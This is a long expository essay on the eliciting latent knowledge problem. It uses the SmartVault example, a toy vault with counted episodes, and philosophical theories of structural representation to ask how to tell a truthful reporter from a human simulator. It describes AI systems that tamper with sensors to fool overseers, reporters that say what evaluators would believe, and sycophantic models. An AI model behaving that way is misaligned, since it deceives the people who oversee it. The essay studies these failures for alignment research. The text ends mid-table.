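# Structural resemblance as a test of whether an AI reporter answers from its model of the world

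## The two reporters and the proposal to tell them apart from inside

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts hidden from the people who question it. A system that forecasts events well may carry information about things that no camera or sensor shows, but its trainers can reward only answers that look right to them. Such training may produce a system that reports the information it carries, or one that works out what a person would believe and reports that. The two can give identical answers to every question that people can check.

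Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem and its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. In a short announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

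Philosophers of mind have studied the related question of what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. Some hold that an internal state represents a thing because relations among internal states mirror relations among things, and because the system uses this match. Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and Nicholas Shea have developed versions of this view. If one of these versions is right, it might offer a way to tell which kind of system one has by examining its workings instead of its answers. No publication appears to apply these theories to ELK, so a test of this kind has to combine alignment research with the philosophy of mental representation.

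### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a diamond in a high-security building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates it. Its core is a predictor, a learned model that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a good score from that model.

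This search selects for videos that look good, which the AI can produce by keeping the diamond safe, replacing it with a fake, or tampering with the camera. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can't rely on reading the plan to spot the trick. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and they dislike the idea of adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

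If the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, its computation must contain some trace of the tampering. The proposal tries to get at that trace by adding a second output, called the reporter. It assumes that the predictor first works out what is going on and then extracts a video from the result. The reporter shares the first stage and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on episodes that people fully understand, for example ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

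### Two ways of answering

To work out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. Some variables may be coarse (whether the diamond is in the room) and others very fine (the voltage on a wire). The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, computes the joint probabilities of all the others, and outputs those for the later footage. The human who supplies the training answers also has a Bayes net, with her own variables. She sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the values of her variables, and answers from the ones the question concerns.

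Nobody expects a trained neural network to be this tidy. Christiano and colleagues defend the assumption as a test case, arguing that a training method should not fail just because the predictor works in a simple way. They also think a realistic predictor would probably use something like this inference among other strategies. The defence seems reasonable when the aim is to find failures, but it is less useful for locating the variables in a real network, where no diagram marks them.

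The *direct translator* is the reporter that ARC wants. It maps the predictor's variables to human concepts and uses them to answer. Suppose the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and answers with whichever of the human's options covers its location.

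The *human simulator* extracts only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor, then runs the human's own inference on them to produce an answer. Christiano and colleagues describe it as filling in the human's variables with what she *would* believe after seeing all that, whereas the other reporter fills them in with what she *should* believe.

An appendix to their report makes the contrast exact with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor there thinks in cells. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A question asks how probable it is that a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. Write *w* for a complete history of the grid, P(*w*) for the probability that the predictor assigns to it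 given the observations so far, and o(*w*) for everything the humans would observe if it were the true history. Let M(*w*) be 1 if the cell pattern for the object occurs in *w* at that place and time, and 0 otherwise. Let H(o(*w*)) be the probability that a human would give to the object's being there after seeing o(*w*). Summing over all histories:

Direct translator's answer = Σ P(*w*) · M(*w*)

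Human simulator's answer = Σ P(*w*) · H(o(*w*))

Both reporters use the predictor's probabilities. Unlike the other reporter, the simulator takes a history into account only through the observations that the history produces, so it doesn't distinguish between two histories that look the same to a human, even if different things happened in them.

### A toy vault

A smaller vault makes the difference easy to count. Let D mean that the diamond is present and T that someone has tampered with the camera. The video shows a diamond when D or T holds, and the human believes the video. Assume also that the predictor gets D and T right every time. In 100 episodes the following happens:

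| Episodes | Diamond present (D) | Camera tampered with (T) | Video shows a diamond | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | no | yes | present | present |
| 30 | no | no | no | absent | absent |
| 20 | no | yes | yes | absent | present |

Both reporters are right on all 80 episodes without tampering. Over all 100 episodes, the direct translator is right every time and the human simulator is right 80 times.

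The first and last rows reproduce a comparison from *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions to the problem. The comparison uses two worlds with the same video, one with the diamond on its pedestal and one without. The direct translator gives different answers in the two worlds, but the simulator must give the same answer in both because its answer depends only on the video.

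### Why the training data do not separate them

Suppose the developers train a reporter on the 80 episodes that the human judges correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same 80 answers, so they receive the same loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, so the data don't favor either reporter. Which one the developers get depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

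Adding the 20 tampered episodes makes matters worse if the human labels them, because she labels them all "present". Against her labels, the simulator now scores 100 out of 100 and the direct translator 80. Even one tampered episode that she labelled would put the simulator ahead, by 81 to 80. Christiano and colleagues recognise that bad labels favour the simulator, but they consider this problem more tractable than a tie on perfect labels, which worries them more. To address bad labels, developers could, for instance, penalise an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better, and could train an AI critic to point out how she might be mistaken.

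True labels for the 20 episodes would distinguish the two reporters in the toy vault. Christiano and colleagues consider getting such labels from a trusted person who runs the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then labels the episode herself. She might exploit one of a hundred software flaws while the observer considers only three others. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the episode wrong, but one that simulates a more diligent observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

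Another idea is to have AI assistants teach people as much as possible before they label anything. The reporter can then simulate the best-informed person this process produces. The problem returns if gradient descent gives the predictor some knowledge more efficiently than assistants can explain it to people, which ARC finds plausible. A further proposal, to have people adopt the best-predicting network as their own, runs into ontology mismatch, in which the predictor's variables do not correspond simply to human concepts. These are worst-case arguments. ARC counts a method as failed once someone describes a plausible situation in which it breaks, so its counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a simulator.

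Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of the point. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are networks like Bayes nets with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. An evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. A system that always answers with that guess is an "evaluation simulator", a category that includes ARC's human simulator and also covers evaluators that are not human. Two of their results correspond to the two cases above:

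- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The toy human makes such mistakes, since she is wrong exactly when T holds.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training *may* produce the simulator. The 80 untampered episodes are a case of this kind.

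The second result is the one that matters for careful developers, and it depends heavily on its condition of indifference. Real training is not indifferent, because neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first. If direct translation were the simpler function, training might settle on it. Christiano and colleagues also consider this hope, but they describe predictors for which the simulator is simpler. Friedl and colleagues claim only that behaviour-based feedback cannot guarantee an honest system. For further work, they suggest, among other things, basing the feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

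Some researchers are still trying to get better answers from feedback on behaviour. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite the direct translator and the human simulator as part of the motivation for their method. They attach to each training example a description of the evaluator who judged it, and after training they ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In one experiment a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct, and training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers to a degree that depended on how suggestible the described evaluator was. When the description was of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which the model had never seen in training, it accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

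The average covers nine training runs in which Harris and colleagues changed only the random seed, and in three of them the model remained sycophantic. They could see this because sums have an answer key. With tampering that no human can detect, developers could not tell from the answers whether the model was still sycophantic. The Alignment Research Center had already warned about this family of methods in its contest results, saying that a model that learns from a numbered series of better and better evaluators may behave badly when asked for a number that the training process could never have produced.

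### Looking inside the reporter

Friedl and colleagues' result concerns training that depends on behaviour alone, and the two reporters differ in more than behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that the simulator needs the observations from the predictor, while the direct translator needs intermediate results from earlier in the predictor's computation. Several contestants tried to design training penalties based on this difference. Others proposed looking for structural similarities between a reporter and a model known to predict human behaviour accurately. ARC replied that a simulator's internal form could be scrambled in a way that hides the similarity.

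Describing such a difference requires the distinction philosophers draw between vehicle and content. A *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, described without reference to its meaning. In a mercury thermometer it is the height of the column, and in a neural network it might be the activation of one unit or a pattern across many. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as a temperature of 20 degrees. Researchers can observe vehicles directly with interpretability tools. They can record that a certain unit had the value 0.9 and find out which later units depend on it. But they cannot tell from this value alone whether its content is that there is a diamond, that the video shows a diamond, or that the owner thinks there is one.

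In its first and simplest form, the proposal sorts reporters according to what is represented by the internal variables they use. A *world variable* is an internal variable of the predictor that represents a state of affairs, such as where the diamond is. A *human-belief variable* is one that represents what a human would conclude from the observations. A reporter is a direct translator if it reads world variables, and a human simulator if it relies on a model of a human.

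In the toy vault, researchers could use this rule to classify the reporter before any undetectable tampering took place, if they could trace how it computes its answers. On the 80 untampered episodes, the presence of the diamond, the picture on the video and the human's belief all agree, so the answers don't distinguish the two reporters. But even on those episodes, the direct translator computes its answer from the predictor's variable for D, while the simulator computes its answer by working out what the human would believe from the predicted video.

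The rule needs to be more precise. The predictor computes the predicted video from D and T, so the simulator's answer also depends indirectly on the variable for D. "Reads world variables" must therefore mean something like reading D by a route that does not pass through the video and the human's reaction to it. Human concepts inside a reporter are not evidence of simulation, because the direct translator also needs them to encode which locations count as "inside the SmartVault". The translator does not need the human's way of inferring the diamond's location from a video. The Alignment Research Center also describes how training might produce a mixed reporter, which translates directly where the predictor represents knowledge in one way and simulates a human where the predictor represents it in another. A single verdict on such a reporter would be wrong for some questions.

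The larger difficulty is that the rule assumes we already know what the predictor's states represent. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the predictor that is active in the 50 episodes with a diamond and inactive in the 30 without. Those 80 episodes would equally support labelling it "diamond present", "video shows a diamond" or "human believes there is a diamond", and under the simple rule her choice of label would decide whether a reporter that uses the unit counts as direct. She needs some further basis for saying what the unit represents. Under resemblance theories, that basis would be whether the unit's states relate to the predictor's other states in a way that matches the relations among the diamond, the camera and the thief.

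## What a structural resemblance is and why one is easy to find

To use resemblance to determine what her unit represents, the researcher needs to define exactly when relations inside the predictor match relations in the vault. She also needs to limit which relations count, because otherwise she can nearly always find a match.

### The definition

Take a set of vehicles and a relation R that holds between some pairs of them. The vehicles might be units in a network, and R(*a*, *b*) might mean that *a* and *b* tend to be active together. Take also a set of things in the world and a relation S between some pairs of those, such as being next to each other. A *structural correspondence* is a function f that assigns a thing to every vehicle in such a way that, for all vehicles *a* and *b*,

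if R(*a*, *b*), then S(f(*a*), f(*b*)).

Mathematicians call this kind of function a *homomorphism*. It may assign several vehicles to one thing, and the direct translator must do this because many exact positions of the diamond fall under the single option "inside the SmartVault". An *isomorphism* pairs the vehicles and the things one to one, with none left over, and preserves the relation in both directions, so that R(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if S(f(*a*), f(*b*)) does. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) takes a definition from the recent literature that lies between the two. Several vehicles may share a thing, but every thing must have at least one vehicle, and the relation must be preserved in both directions.

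A small example shows why the direction matters. A corridor has five places in a row, A to E, and a system has five internal states, 1 to 5. R links each state to the next one in the series, and S links neighbouring places. One function sends states 1, 3 and 5 to place A and states 2 and 4 to place B. It is a homomorphism because every linked pair of states goes to a pair of neighbouring places, even though it uses only two of the five places. Of the 42 functions that meet this one-way condition, only 2 use all five places. Artiga's version excludes the other 40. It excludes the function described here because states 1 and 4 go to neighbouring places although R does not link them.

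Under all of these definitions, the vehicles can resemble the things structurally without looking like them. In everyday speech, one object resembles another when they share a property, as a portrait may share its sitter's hair colour. A structural correspondence needs only a shared pattern of relations. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman used the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone. A theory of what networks represent has to use structural resemblance, because nothing inside the predictor has the visible properties of the objects it represents, such as sparkling or sitting on a pedestal.

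### Place cells

The best-known biological example comes from the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain used in memory and navigation. It contains *place cells*, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular familiar location. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes how these cells correspond to places. The function f takes each cell to the location where it is most active. R is the tendency of two cells to be active together, which results from strong excitatory connections between them, and S is adjacency in the animal's surroundings. When two places are adjacent, their cells tend to fire together. Joint activity is the relation that mirrors adjacency, so the two cells do not have to be side by side in the brain.

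According to several models of route planning, a rat can use this match while standing still. The network runs "offline", meaning that its activity no longer follows the rat's current position, and the connections between cells are used to find the shortest route to a goal. In these models, the rat relies on relations between cells as well as on what each cell indicates by itself. A list of which cell goes with which place would not be enough to plan a route, because it leaves out which places are adjacent.

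Neuroscientists can also measure joint activity without knowing how the maze is laid out. They therefore identify the internal relation before they look for a match, and they could have found that it doesn't mirror the maze.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its intrinsic character. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this leaves us knowing almost nothing. Any collection with the right number of members has a relation with a given structure, so saying that *some* relation gives the unperceived world that structure tells us only how many things it contains.

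The proof is a recipe for building the missing relation. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, sets it out for functions, and it works in the same way for relations. Choose any one-to-one pairing f between the vehicles and the things. To decide whether R links two vehicles, go across to the things they are paired with, check whether S links those, and carry the answer back:

R(*a*, *b*) if and only if S(f(*a*), f(*b*)).

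The relation R defined this way automatically satisfies the definition of an isomorphism. The recipe doesn't depend on what the vehicles are or how they interact, so it works equally well for neurons, teacups and days of the week.

Newman considered the objection that such a relation is "fictitious" rather than "real", because it has no property beyond holding between the pairs on a list. He answered with four objects, one named by the Roman letter *a* and three by the Greek letters α, β and γ. Listing the three pairs that include *a* gives a fictitious relation. But the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" links exactly the same pairs, and it is real, though trivial. Anyone who knows enough about the objects to name them can construct relations of this sort.

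The defender could then require the relation to be *important*. Newman thought this failed too. Russell had said that we know nothing about the relations among unperceived events except which events they link, so we would have no basis for ranking one relation above another. We would have to treat importance as a basic quality of the world, which Newman called absurd. He concluded that Russell must allow us direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity, and claim only that we know the world's structure *with respect to that relation*.

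Russell accepted the criticism in a letter of 24 April 1928 (transcribed in Grattan-Guinness 2012, *Logic, Topology and Physics*), agreeing that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial". He said he had never really meant them, because he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events are continuous in space and time and can overlap there. He regarded this overlap as a relation we can perceive. Twenty years later, in *Human Knowledge*, he wrote that a claim about the geometry of space-time has substantial empirical content only if the relation that orders space-time comes from experience.

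### Counting matches in a corridor

In the corridor, state 1 can be paired with any of the five places, state 2 with any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 one-to-one pairings. Unless we fix R before seeing the pairing, Newman's recipe gives a suitable relation for every pairing, so all 120 count as matches. Finding a match then shows only that there are five states.

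Suppose we fix R in advance as the chain 1–2–3–4–5, perhaps because we have measured which states tend to follow one another. State 1 has only one neighbour, so it must be paired with A or E, the only places with one neighbour. That choice determines where every other state goes, which leaves two possible pairings, one running from A to E and the other from E to A. If we also know that state 1 belongs to A, only one pairing is left. Knowing that state 3 belongs to the middle place would not help, because both pairings put it there.

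How many pairings we rule out by fixing the relation depends on the structure. A row of ten places has 3,628,800 pairings, and fixing the chain still cuts them to 2. More pairings survive in symmetrical structures. Newman describes a society of four people in which each knows exactly two of the others, so the acquaintances form a ring. The four people can be paired with four dots on a circle in 24 ways, and 8 of these survive when the relation is fixed, because we can turn the ring to any of four positions, with or without flipping it over.

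Allowing for error also weakens the test. Shea notes that a map is still useful when one of its points is slightly out of place, and any real test on a neural network would have to accept approximate matches. If we accept any pairing that preserves at least three of the four links in the corridor, 18 of the 120 pairings pass instead of 2. One of them swaps the first two places and leaves the rest in order, which seems a forgivable error. Another puts the states in the order 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 along the corridor, and a rat that planned its routes by that map would often get lost.

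Small structures can also match by luck. There are 210 ways to draw four links among five states, and 60 of them form a single chain, as the five places in the corridor do. So even if a researcher fixes the relation honestly, she will find some pairing that matches four random links to the corridor 2 times in 7. With nine random links among ten states, the chance falls to about 1 in 490. If she also names the pairing before she looks, random links match the five-place corridor only 1 time in 210.

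### What can fix the relation

A resemblance is informative, then, only if something other than the wish to find a match determines which relations to compare. Shea illustrates this with honeybees, whose dances guide other bees to nectar. In his simplified version the number of waggles in a dance goes with the distance to the nectar, and he compares a regular code with a scrambled one:

| Waggles | Distance in the regular code | Distance in the scrambled code |
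|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Both codes are isomorphisms in the liberal sense. Even in the scrambled code, "one more waggle" corresponds to an operation on distances, which takes 75 m to 300 m, 300 m to 60 m, and so on down the column. Shea points out that we can describe this operation only by listing its cases. If we fix the relations as "more waggles" and "nearer", the regular code is the only one of the 120 possible pairings that preserves them.

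His proposed restriction is roughly that the relation among the vehicles should be a natural one that the system can detect and respond to, as a person with a street map can see which of two routes is shorter on the paper. The things the vehicles correspond to should also affect whether the system's behaviour succeeds. Cummins, O'Brien and Opie, and Shea in his later work each restrict the relation differently, and their verdicts on the two reporters depend on the restriction they use.

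The restriction must rule out more than scrambled codes. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off otherwise. The cell's firing rate is, say, 50 times higher when it is on, and ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than ordinary background noise. Both relations are natural enough and they correspond, so this simple detector meets the formal definition. Artiga answers that the cricket uses each state of the cell but not the relation between them.

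The researcher's unit in the predictor is in the same position. It has two states, on and off, and every yes-or-no fact about the vault also has two. That leaves hardly any structure that could fail to match, so she has to examine how the unit connects with other units.

Even with the relation fixed, mirror-image and rotated mappings are still possible. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, calls this general difficulty the "non-uniqueness problem" and proposes that causal history determines which thing a state refers to, while something like isomorphism determines what the state represents about it. In the corridor, a record that state 1 first arose when the animal was at end A would tie state 1 to that end. The proposal is attractive for neural networks because developers can in principle save copies of a network throughout training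 and see which inputs shaped a given unit.

### An interpretation that makes every answer true

The freedom that Newman identified is a problem for ELK even if developers could guarantee that a reporter always translates and never simulates. The trainer's answers can be treated as sentences, and the reporter as a dictionary that assigns something in the predictor's network to each term. Logicians say that a sentence is true *under an interpretation* when the items assigned to its terms are as the sentence describes. This kind of truth is easy to achieve, because Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. Training rewards a dictionary for making the trainer's answers true, whether or not it assigns the predictor's state for diamonds to the term "diamond".

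In the toy vault, the predictor is always in one of three kinds of state: a diamond with no tampering, no diamond with no tampering, or no diamond with tampering. A dictionary entry for "The diamond is present" specifies whether the sentence is true in each kind of state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible entries. If the trainer answers consistently, exactly one of the eight makes all her answers true, even if she is wrong about the diamond.

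Only two entries make all her answers on the 80 untampered episodes true. One uses the variable for D to determine whether the sentence is true, and the other uses a variable V for whether the video shows a diamond. If she also labels the 20 tampered episodes, only the entry that uses V makes all her answers true.

A more elaborate reporter could first work out what the trainer would say and then construct a dictionary under which that answer is true, with a new dictionary for each question if necessary. It would formally always be translating but would give the same answers as a human simulator, so a guarantee that it translates would be useless.

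More data and a penalty on complexity would remove many accidental interpretations, but not V, which is a simple variable and fits a deceived trainer's answers perfectly.

The argument is weaker once the dictionary has to preserve relations. Suppose one dictionary must serve for all questions and covers three terms, "the diamond is present", "someone has tampered with the camera" and "the video shows a diamond". If it assigns each term to a different variable among D, T and V, there are 6 possible dictionaries. The trainer knows that what the video shows depends on the diamond and on tampering, not vice versa. The predictor computes V from D and T, so a dictionary preserves this dependence only if it assigns "the video shows a diamond" to V. This rules out every dictionary that assigns "the diamond is present" to V.

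Two dictionaries are left, the correct one and one that swaps D and T. The swapped one still fits because the video shows a diamond when D *or* T holds, and the order makes no difference. Ordinary labels can rule it out. T is off in all 80 untampered episodes, but the trainer answered "present" in 50 of them, so the diamond can't be T.

Fixing the relations therefore defeats the version of the argument that relies on arbitrary dictionaries, but only if the researcher finds the variables and their dependence in the network rather than constructing them to fit. If she can define a "variable" as any function of the network's activations, however complicated, she regains the freedom that Newman's argument depends on. Recent interpretability research has shown that such unrestricted maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

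Another interpretation remains possible even when she is careful. Williams points out that a system's states may correspond to one structure only because that structure corresponds to a second, and it is the second that explains the system's behaviour. Suppose that the predictor models the vault's owner and has a second set of three variables for the diamond, the tampering and the video *as the owner pictures them*. If the owner understands how cameras work, these variables depend on one another in the same way as their counterparts in the vault. A dictionary that assigns all the terms to this second set then preserves the dependence as well as the correct dictionary does. It gives the same answers as the correct dictionary on the 80 untampered episodes, but on the tampered ones it gives what the owner believes.

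## Three theories of content and their verdicts on the two reporters

A dictionary that maps the trainer's terms onto the owner's picture of the vault preserves every relation that the correct dictionary preserves. To reject it, a researcher needs a theory of content, which explains why a vehicle stands for one thing rather than the others it also matches. Cummins, O'Brien and Opie, and Shea all say that resemblance helps determine content. They disagree about how far content depends on the way a system uses its vehicles, so their theories classify the human simulator differently.

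To compare the three theories, suppose that each reporter in the toy vault has one final internal state that is on when it answers "present" and off when it answers "absent". In the 20 tampered episodes, the translator's state is off and the simulator's is on. The simulator's state is either a false representation of the diamond or a true representation of the owner's belief, and a theory of content should settle which.

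### Content, target and error

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, started from error because he thought other theories of representation could not make sense of it. His main example is a chess program that stores each board position as a table of squares and pieces. In an endgame, the program considers a series of moves and needs a table of the resulting position. Instead it builds a table of a different position, a stalemate, and rejects a move because of a stalemate that would not have happened. The table represents the stalemate accurately, and the program's error is to use it for the position it was considering.

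In Cummins's terms, the table's *content* is the position it represents, and its *target* is the position the program needed to represent at that point. Error is a mismatch between content and target. A mismatch is possible only if the two can vary independently, so Cummins explains them separately.

In Cummins's theory, a mechanism's function determines the target of a representation, and isomorphism determines its content. If the function of a simple visual system is to represent the layout of nearby objects, for example, then its target is whatever layout is in front of the animal at that moment. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who bases her own theory of content on biological function, explains in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that on Cummins's view a vehicle equally represents every structure that matches its own. Content in this sense is intrinsic because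 it depends on the vehicle's own structure, so the vehicle would keep its content if we moved it to another system.

Cummins excludes use from content because he thinks including it leaves too little room for error. In *More about Error*, the third chapter of his book, he distinguishes accuracy from effectiveness. One of his examples is a field mouse living where crows greatly outnumber hawks. A mouse that quickly identifies many crows as hawks, but never misses a hawk, may do better than a slower mouse that makes fewer mistakes. If "accurate" meant "effective", we could not say that the quick mouse does well despite its errors. Likewise, a reporter that gets a low loss by matching mistaken labels gives answers that are effective in training but can still be inaccurate.

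### Whether the simulator is mistaken about the vault

If the reporter's function is to describe the vault, the simulator fits Cummins's scheme well. It applies a representation of the owner's belief to the target "state of the vault", much as the chess program applied a table of one position to a different position. In the 80 untampered episodes, the vault is as the owner pictures it, so anything isomorphic to her picture is also isomorphic to the vault, and the representation is correct. In the 20 tampered episodes, the representation is incorrect because her picture is wrong.

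If the reporter's function is instead to predict the owner's labels, the target is her belief. The simulator then makes no errors, and the direct translator makes 20. The contents stay the same, because in Cummins's theory they do not depend on the function. A researcher could therefore ask which reporter represents the owner's belief before deciding what either reporter is for.

Cummins also distinguishes two kinds of error. A *forced error* happens when a system's scheme of representation contains nothing that represents the target. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, cannot represent that one temperature is twice another. An *unforced error* happens when the scheme contains a correct representation and the system applies a different one, as when a zoologist who knows about voles mistakes one for a mouse.

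The simulator's 20 errors are forced or unforced depending on what we include in the scheme. Its model of the owner has two states, since she believes either that the diamond is present or that it is absent, and she never suspects the camera. The vault has three kinds of state, and nothing in the model of the owner represents a missing diamond with a tampered camera. If the scheme includes only that model, the errors are forced. But the predictor has a variable for tampering, so the errors are unforced if we include its variables too.

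If the predictor had no variable for tampering, developers would need a better predictor. When it has one, the knowledge is latent and they need a reporter that draws on it. Cummins makes a similar distinction between what a scheme can express and what a particular system can do with it. For example, English grammar allows clauses to be nested without limit, but people lose track at a depth of about three.

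Millikan's main objection is close to Newman's. We can't say what a physical object is isomorphic to until we have chosen some of its parts and relations and a rule for mapping them. She thinks the choice must come from how the part of the system that reads the representation is designed to read it. Cummins doesn't allow this. He would count a map as accurate even if it were upside down relative to its user. Millikan argues that without a rule, a structure in the chess program could represent any chess position.

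The toy vault contains a small example of her problem. In a tampered episode, the diamond is absent, the camera has been compromised, and the video shows a diamond. The owner sees the same video and thinks the diamond is present and the camera is fine. In both the vault and the owner's picture of it, one of two causes is on, the other is off, and the effect is on. If we map "diamond" in her picture to tampering in the vault, and "tampering" in her picture to the diamond in the vault, her false picture is isomorphic to the vault's true state. If isomorphism were enough for correctness, the simulator would be correct in all 100 episodes.

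Ordinary labels ruled out a swap of this kind earlier, because the trainer said "present" when nobody had touched the camera. But labels reflect how people use a word or a state, and Cummins holds that use doesn't determine content. He could pick the mapping by how the reporter reads the structure, but then the content would no longer be intrinsic.

### Completing a resemblance with interpretation

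O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, give a limited role to how a representation is used. They think representation involves a vehicle, an object and an interpretation. Physical relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the objects. Interpretation is the effect a vehicle has on the system containing it, either causing further thoughts or changing how the system is disposed to behave towards the object.

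Interpretation also helps O'Brien and Opie answer the philosopher Nelson Goodman's objection that resemblance is symmetrical and representation isn't. The owner's belief resembles the simulator's state as much as the state resembles the belief, but nobody thinks her belief is about the simulator. They can reply that the simulator's state affects how the reporter behaves towards something else, whereas her belief has no such effect on her behaviour towards the reporter.

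A thermostat, for example, contains a metal strip that bends more as the room gets warmer. The series of possible curvatures mirrors the series of possible temperatures, but also many other series, such as a range of pressures. The strip switches a furnace that heats the room, so the system's behaviour is directed at air temperature, which makes temperature the domain the strip represents. Resemblance then determines which curvature represents which temperature.

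A reporter only gives answers, so its domain depends on how those answers are used. In the SmartVault, people use them to reject plans that would lose the diamond. That behaviour is directed at the diamond, so the simulator's "on" state means that the diamond is present, which is false in the 20 tampered episodes. If another program used the same answers to predict which plans the owner would approve, the domain would be her beliefs, and the same state in the same network would be true in all 100 episodes.

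The verdict for the SmartVault seems right, since people who ask about the diamond want to count the simulator's answer as false. However, it doesn't help them tell the reporters apart. Both reporters' final states represent the diamond, and they differ only in that the simulator's is wrong in 20 episodes. A researcher could see this difference only if she already knew where the diamond was. To tell the reporters apart without knowing that, she would have to apply the theory to the earlier states from which the reporter works out its answer.

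The requirement that the relations be physical causes some trouble for networks on digital chips, because two activation patterns that are close together mathematically may be stored far apart in memory. If "physical" includes causal relations, such as one unit's tendency to raise another's activation, networks can meet the requirement, and researchers can measure these relations by changing one unit and recording the other. If it includes only properties such as position and size, networks probably can't meet it.

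### When processing exploits a resemblance

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) treats use as central to content, which helps to explain how a system performs its *task functions*. These are outcomes that the system produces in a range of conditions and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. For example, if a rat has found food at a certain place and can return there from many starting points, reaching that place is one of its task functions.

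He builds up to content in two steps. A structural correspondence is *exploitable* if it meets two conditions:

- The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles.
- The corresponding things and the relation among them matter to the system, given its task functions.

Processing in the rat's hippocampus is sensitive to which place cells tend to activate one another but not to the cells' colour, so a correspondence between cell colours and places would not be exploitable. Distances between places matter to the rat because it needs short routes to food.

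The correspondence determines content only if the system exploits it. Shea requires it to play "an unmediated role in explaining" how the system performs its task functions, through an algorithm that the vehicles carry out. "Unmediated" excludes cases like the one Williams raised, in which the vehicles match one structure but the system's success depends on a second structure that the first one matches. Williams applies this condition to language models.

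Shea's two conditions exclude many accidental matches. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately, and they exploit only its correlation with a predator, not any relation between calls.

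Whether a system exploits a structural resemblance can depend on a small difference in how it works. In an example from Cummins, a pin moves along a slit in a card as a driverless car moves through a maze, and bends in the slit turn the wheels. Shea adds details that make finding the exit a task function of the car. If the car registers its position only at the start and then measures how far it has travelled, it depends on the match between distances on the card and distances in the maze. If it detected its position at every moment, it would not exploit that match, even with the same card.

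The direct translator in the toy vault resembles the car that always detects its position. It copies one variable, so it relies on that variable's correlation with the diamond and not on any relation between variables. Shea accepts correlations as another basis for content, so the translator's state can still represent the diamond. The structural correspondence is in the predictor, which computes the video from the diamond and the tampering. A translator for a realistic predictor would probably exploit relations too, for instance to work out from a grid of positions whether the diamond is inside the building.

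Shea also requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how later processing responds to them. Otherwise a look-up table, which assigns a response to each vehicle separately, would count as exploiting a structure just because some of its responses are alike. This rules out the elaborate reporter that builds a new dictionary for every question, because the relations it preserves exist only in its own responses. The requirement also answers Newman's objection, because the system's processing determines which relation to compare.

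### Success by the truth and success by the labels

Shea's condition refers to success, and the toy vault has two standards of success. The table gives the number of successful answers in 100 episodes.

| Standard of success | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
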